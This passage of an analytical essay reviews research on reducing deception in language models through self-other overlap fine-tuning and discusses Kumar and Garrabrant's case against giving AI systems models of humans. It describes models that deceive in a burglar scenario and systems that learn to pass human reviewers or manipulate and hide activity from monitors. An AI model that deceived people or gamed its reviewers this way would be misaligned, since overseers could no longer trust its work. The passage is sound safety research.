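| Both want the espresso machine, and Bob asks where it is | Dining room | Dining room | Dining room |
| Bob wants the fork and asks where it is; the model wants the machine | Bedroom | Dining room | Dining room |
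| Bob wants the machine and asks where it is; the model wants the fork | Dining room | Bedroom | Dining room |

The order of the rooms should vary too. In all the published templates, the room with the valuable object comes second in both the description and the question. Mistral failed on the treasure hunt, so it hadn't simply learned to name the second room everywhere, but a weaker preference for that room could still explain part of the effect.

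Some of the fine-tuned answers are odd for an honest model. In one published example, the model points Bob to the dining room and adds that the fork in the bedroom is "a decoy to mislead others". In another, it says that a gaming PC is likely to be in the playroom because people would use it most there, although the scenario already includes the PC's location. These are only two examples, and a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence. Still, fine-tuning seems more likely to have changed which room the model picks than to have made it consider what Bob believes.

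Scoring only which room the model names also misses part of what people mean by deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several measures with human ratings. A count of false statements correlated with the ratings at 0.61, while a measure of how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth correlated at 0.79. A model that named the right room and then talked Bob out of going there would still be deceptive by the second measure.

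The internal changes were fairly small. Carauleanu and colleagues measured the remaining difference between self and other on 52 pairs of sentences much like the ones in training. In the MLP layers, which process each token separately, the mean squared difference fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. Since these are squares, the typical difference shrank by only about 15% and 27%. In Gemma, it didn't change in the MLP layers but shrank by about 16% in the attention layers. A small shift can flip a choice between two rooms, as it flips the toy network's answer in the meeting example. So the models could lose most of their deception even though the distinction between self and other remained largely intact.

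The experiment lacks an obvious control, which is the same training on pairs about two other people, such as Alice and Bob. If that reduced deception just as much, the distinction between self and other would not explain the reduction. Training on pairs about two household objects would show how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

Another useful comparison would be with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. When Anthropic compared methods for making models honest in 2025, simple prompting and fine-tuning worked better than more complicated methods such as steering towards honesty. Asking for honesty had no effect in the burglar scenario, perhaps because that scenario explicitly gives the model the goal of keeping others from the object. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) found that 8 of 18 models deceived significantly less in a game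 called Matching Pennies when reminded that lying is morally wrong.

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on two simple software agents in a simulated space. The blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. The red agent doesn't, so it follows the blue one. The researchers rewarded the blue agent for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark, then added an overlap loss. Afterward, the blue agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. But "self" here meant that the red agent was out of view, and "other" meant that it was in view. The loss therefore pushed the blue agent to react less to the red one, and an agent that ignores others can neither lure them into traps nor help them.

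### Whether the model still knows what Bob thinks

A model needs the distinction between self and other for much of what it does with users. In the meeting example, an assistant that had merged its own perspective with the user's might assume that the user also knows the right day, and fail to mention the mix-up. Training for overlap could plausibly make such egocentric errors more common.

Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this with a scenario called "Perspectives". The model finds an object in one room, Bob finds the same kind of object in another, and a game-show host asks where Bob thinks the object is. After fine-tuning, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys was right 95.2% of the time, down from 100%. The models evidently had not confused Bob with themselves entirely, or they would have named the room where they found their own object.

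But Bob has no false belief in this scenario. The room he explored does contain an object, and the text states that he mentioned seeing it there, so a model can answer by finding the room linked to Bob's name. Bob's room also comes second in the text, like the honest answers in the other templates. In a harder version, the host would move Bob's object after he leaves, and the model would have to answer with the place where Bob thinks it is, even though it is no longer there. A control version, in which Bob watches the move, would show whether the model was tracking what he had seen.

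If egentric errors rose as deception fell, that would be stronger evidence that training had merged self and other than the fall in deception alone. It would also be a good reason not to use the method on an assistant. The researchers respond to this worry by noting that they adjusted activations at a single layer and used task-specific prompts. For the software agents, they also added a loss term that penalised changes in the agent's movements. They used no such term for the language models, but expect larger experiments to include one.

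To bring the method closer to real users, they suggest replacing "you" and "Bob" with the markers for "assistant" and "user", and increasing the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents the user's. But in the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, only the vector for the other speaker's fear made the assistant offer reassurance. Training that merged this vector with the one for the speaker's own fear could produce an assistant that panics along with a frightened user.

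Overlap may also be unstable if training continues. Suppose it leads a system to expect a reward of *V* = 2 when something good happens to someone else, but the actual reward *r* is 0. A standard learning rule corrects the expectation after each experience:

*V* ← *V* + *η*(*r* − *V*).

With *η* = 0.5, *V* falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25, and the system soon stops caring. Humans keep some empathy despite this pressure, so the brain presumably has ways of protecting it. Developers of an artificial system could keep applying the overlap loss during later training, as the AE Studio team did while the blue agent was still earning rewards for deception. Training further without that loss would show whether the deception returns.

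The team says the method could also fail if a model deceived itself or learned to respond inconsistently to the particular sentences in the training pairs. They argue that false beliefs would harm the model's performance, and that rephrasing and translating the pairs would make the training less narrow. The second claim is easy to test, but the first is less convincing because a false belief that rarely affects a graded task would hardly reduce the model's performance.

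### Systems that contain no models of people

Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind and a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant was a research fellow. They use "human model" for anything a system learns about human preferences, judgement or behaviour, including a predictor of whether people will approve of an outcome. The term covers more than a language model's model of its user. Most plans for safe AI have a system learn what people want from what people say and do, so they rely on human models. Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons for caution.

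Their main argument concerns checking a system's work. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its public transport, and human reviewers judge the result. If half of the system's designs are good, and the reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, then the share of approved designs that are good is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers like, so that 60% of its bad designs also pass. The share falls to

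0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

The reviewers' approval is weaker evidence because the system has learned about the reviewers as well as transport. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests instead of the material. A human simulator, which reports what people would believe instead of what is true, is an extreme case of this problem.

Avoiding human models wouldn't remove the problem completely. If developers reject designs that look flawed, adjust the system and try again, they will still tend to end up with a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, since it acts only when developers revise the system, not at every step of the system's search for a design.

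They also worry that a bug could reverse the sign of a system's objective, in which case a system built to solve abstract puzzles would probably do less harm than one with a detailed model of what people value. A good psychological model would also make it easier for a malfunctioning system to manipulate people or hide its activity from them, and an accurate record of human values would give other actors something to threaten. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might also be conscious or pursue goals of its own, though they consider the added risk of misaligned sub-agents small.

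The proposal could also simplify monitoring, though the essay doesn't make this argument. A system that reasons honestly about people and one that manipulates them may have very similar internal activity, because both need to predict how people will react. It should be easier to tell either apart from a system that reasons only about transistors, so developers could treat any representation of a person as a warning sign.

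### Why human models are hard to keep out

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive, and much of the essay is about why the plan may not work. It is unclear how to make good use of a system that has no information about what people want. Tasks also carry information about the people who set them. A transport system has to suit human passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers. Modelling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks. The useful parts of human thinking may also carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

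Human oversight creates a similar difficulty. If people judge only whether a new transistor works, the system can learn little about them from their feedback. If they also judge how the system reasoned, which would probably make it safer in other ways, it can learn a good deal about how people think. A very capable system could also start without human models and build them later, once they became useful. So the plan looks most practical for systems of limited ability in fields such as physics and engineering, and least practical for sales or marketing.

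Language models are an especially bad starting point for building AI without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. For existing language models, the question is whether developers could remove the human models.

The answer depends on what the user model shares with the rest of the network. If it were reserved for users, removing it would be relatively easy but would achieve little, because the network could still model users with what it had learned about characters and third parties. A separate theory of people in general would be a better target. Removing it would eliminate the system's social abilities but might leave its abilities in physics and programming intact, which is roughly what the proposal needs.

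The worst case would be if the network models people with the same machinery it uses for general computation. If it uses the same lookbacks to work out what Bob believes and to retrieve an entry from a list, disabling them would also damage its ability to read lists. Leaving them in place would let it work out who knows what from any conversation it reads. Monitoring would also be less reliable, because an alarm on shared machinery would go off even when no person was involved.

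In ablation studies, changes aimed at theory of mind also harmed copying or entity tracking, which suggests that removing it could damage other abilities. However, one study of specialised neurons found much more selective losses. Filtering people out of the training data probably wouldn't prevent the general machinery from forming, since even a network trained only on simple computer programs learned a similar kind of lookup.

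Searches found no experiment that removed a language model's ability to model people, either by filtering its data or by later training. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge of a particular topic. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) made three models unlearn hazardous material on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Scores on a test of that material fell to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the models still scored 52% on the general exam MMLU. The paper describes general ability as preserved, so it seems feasible to remove a body of knowledge from a model without destroying its general ability.

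However, even narrow unlearning can affect other topics. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and related entities. When asked to complete texts about other named entities, it was more likely than the original model to leave blanks, give people the wrong roles or substitute vague, invented stories. The damage was mild. The clearest difference had an AUC of 0.644, where 0.5 means no detectable difference and 1 means complete separation. There was almost no consistent change on two other sets of prompts.

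Working out what someone believes is an ability that applies to every topic, unlike knowledge of hazardous chemistry or Harry Potter, so we should expect removing it to do more damage. The mild damage from forgetting one fictional world is at best a lower bound. Some of a network's information about people, such as how they respond to flattery or which arguments persuade them, may still behave like a topic. Developers might be able to remove that information without affecting the network's ability to track beliefs. This could make manipulation harder, though perhaps not by much. If models can persuade people without planning around their mental states, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) claims, then some forms of manipulation require less modeling of humans than Kumar and Garrabrant assumed.

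An experiment on small models could measure what filtering achieves. Researchers would train one network on programs, proofs and physics simulations with as few traces of people as possible, and a second on the same data plus stories and conversations. They would then give both a small number of stories about characters with true and false beliefs, and count how many each needed to answer new questions correctly. If the first network learned almost as quickly as the second, filtering would have removed knowledge about people but left most of the machinery for modelling them. If it needed far more stories, but was just as good at programs and proofs, a capable system without models of people would look more achievable.
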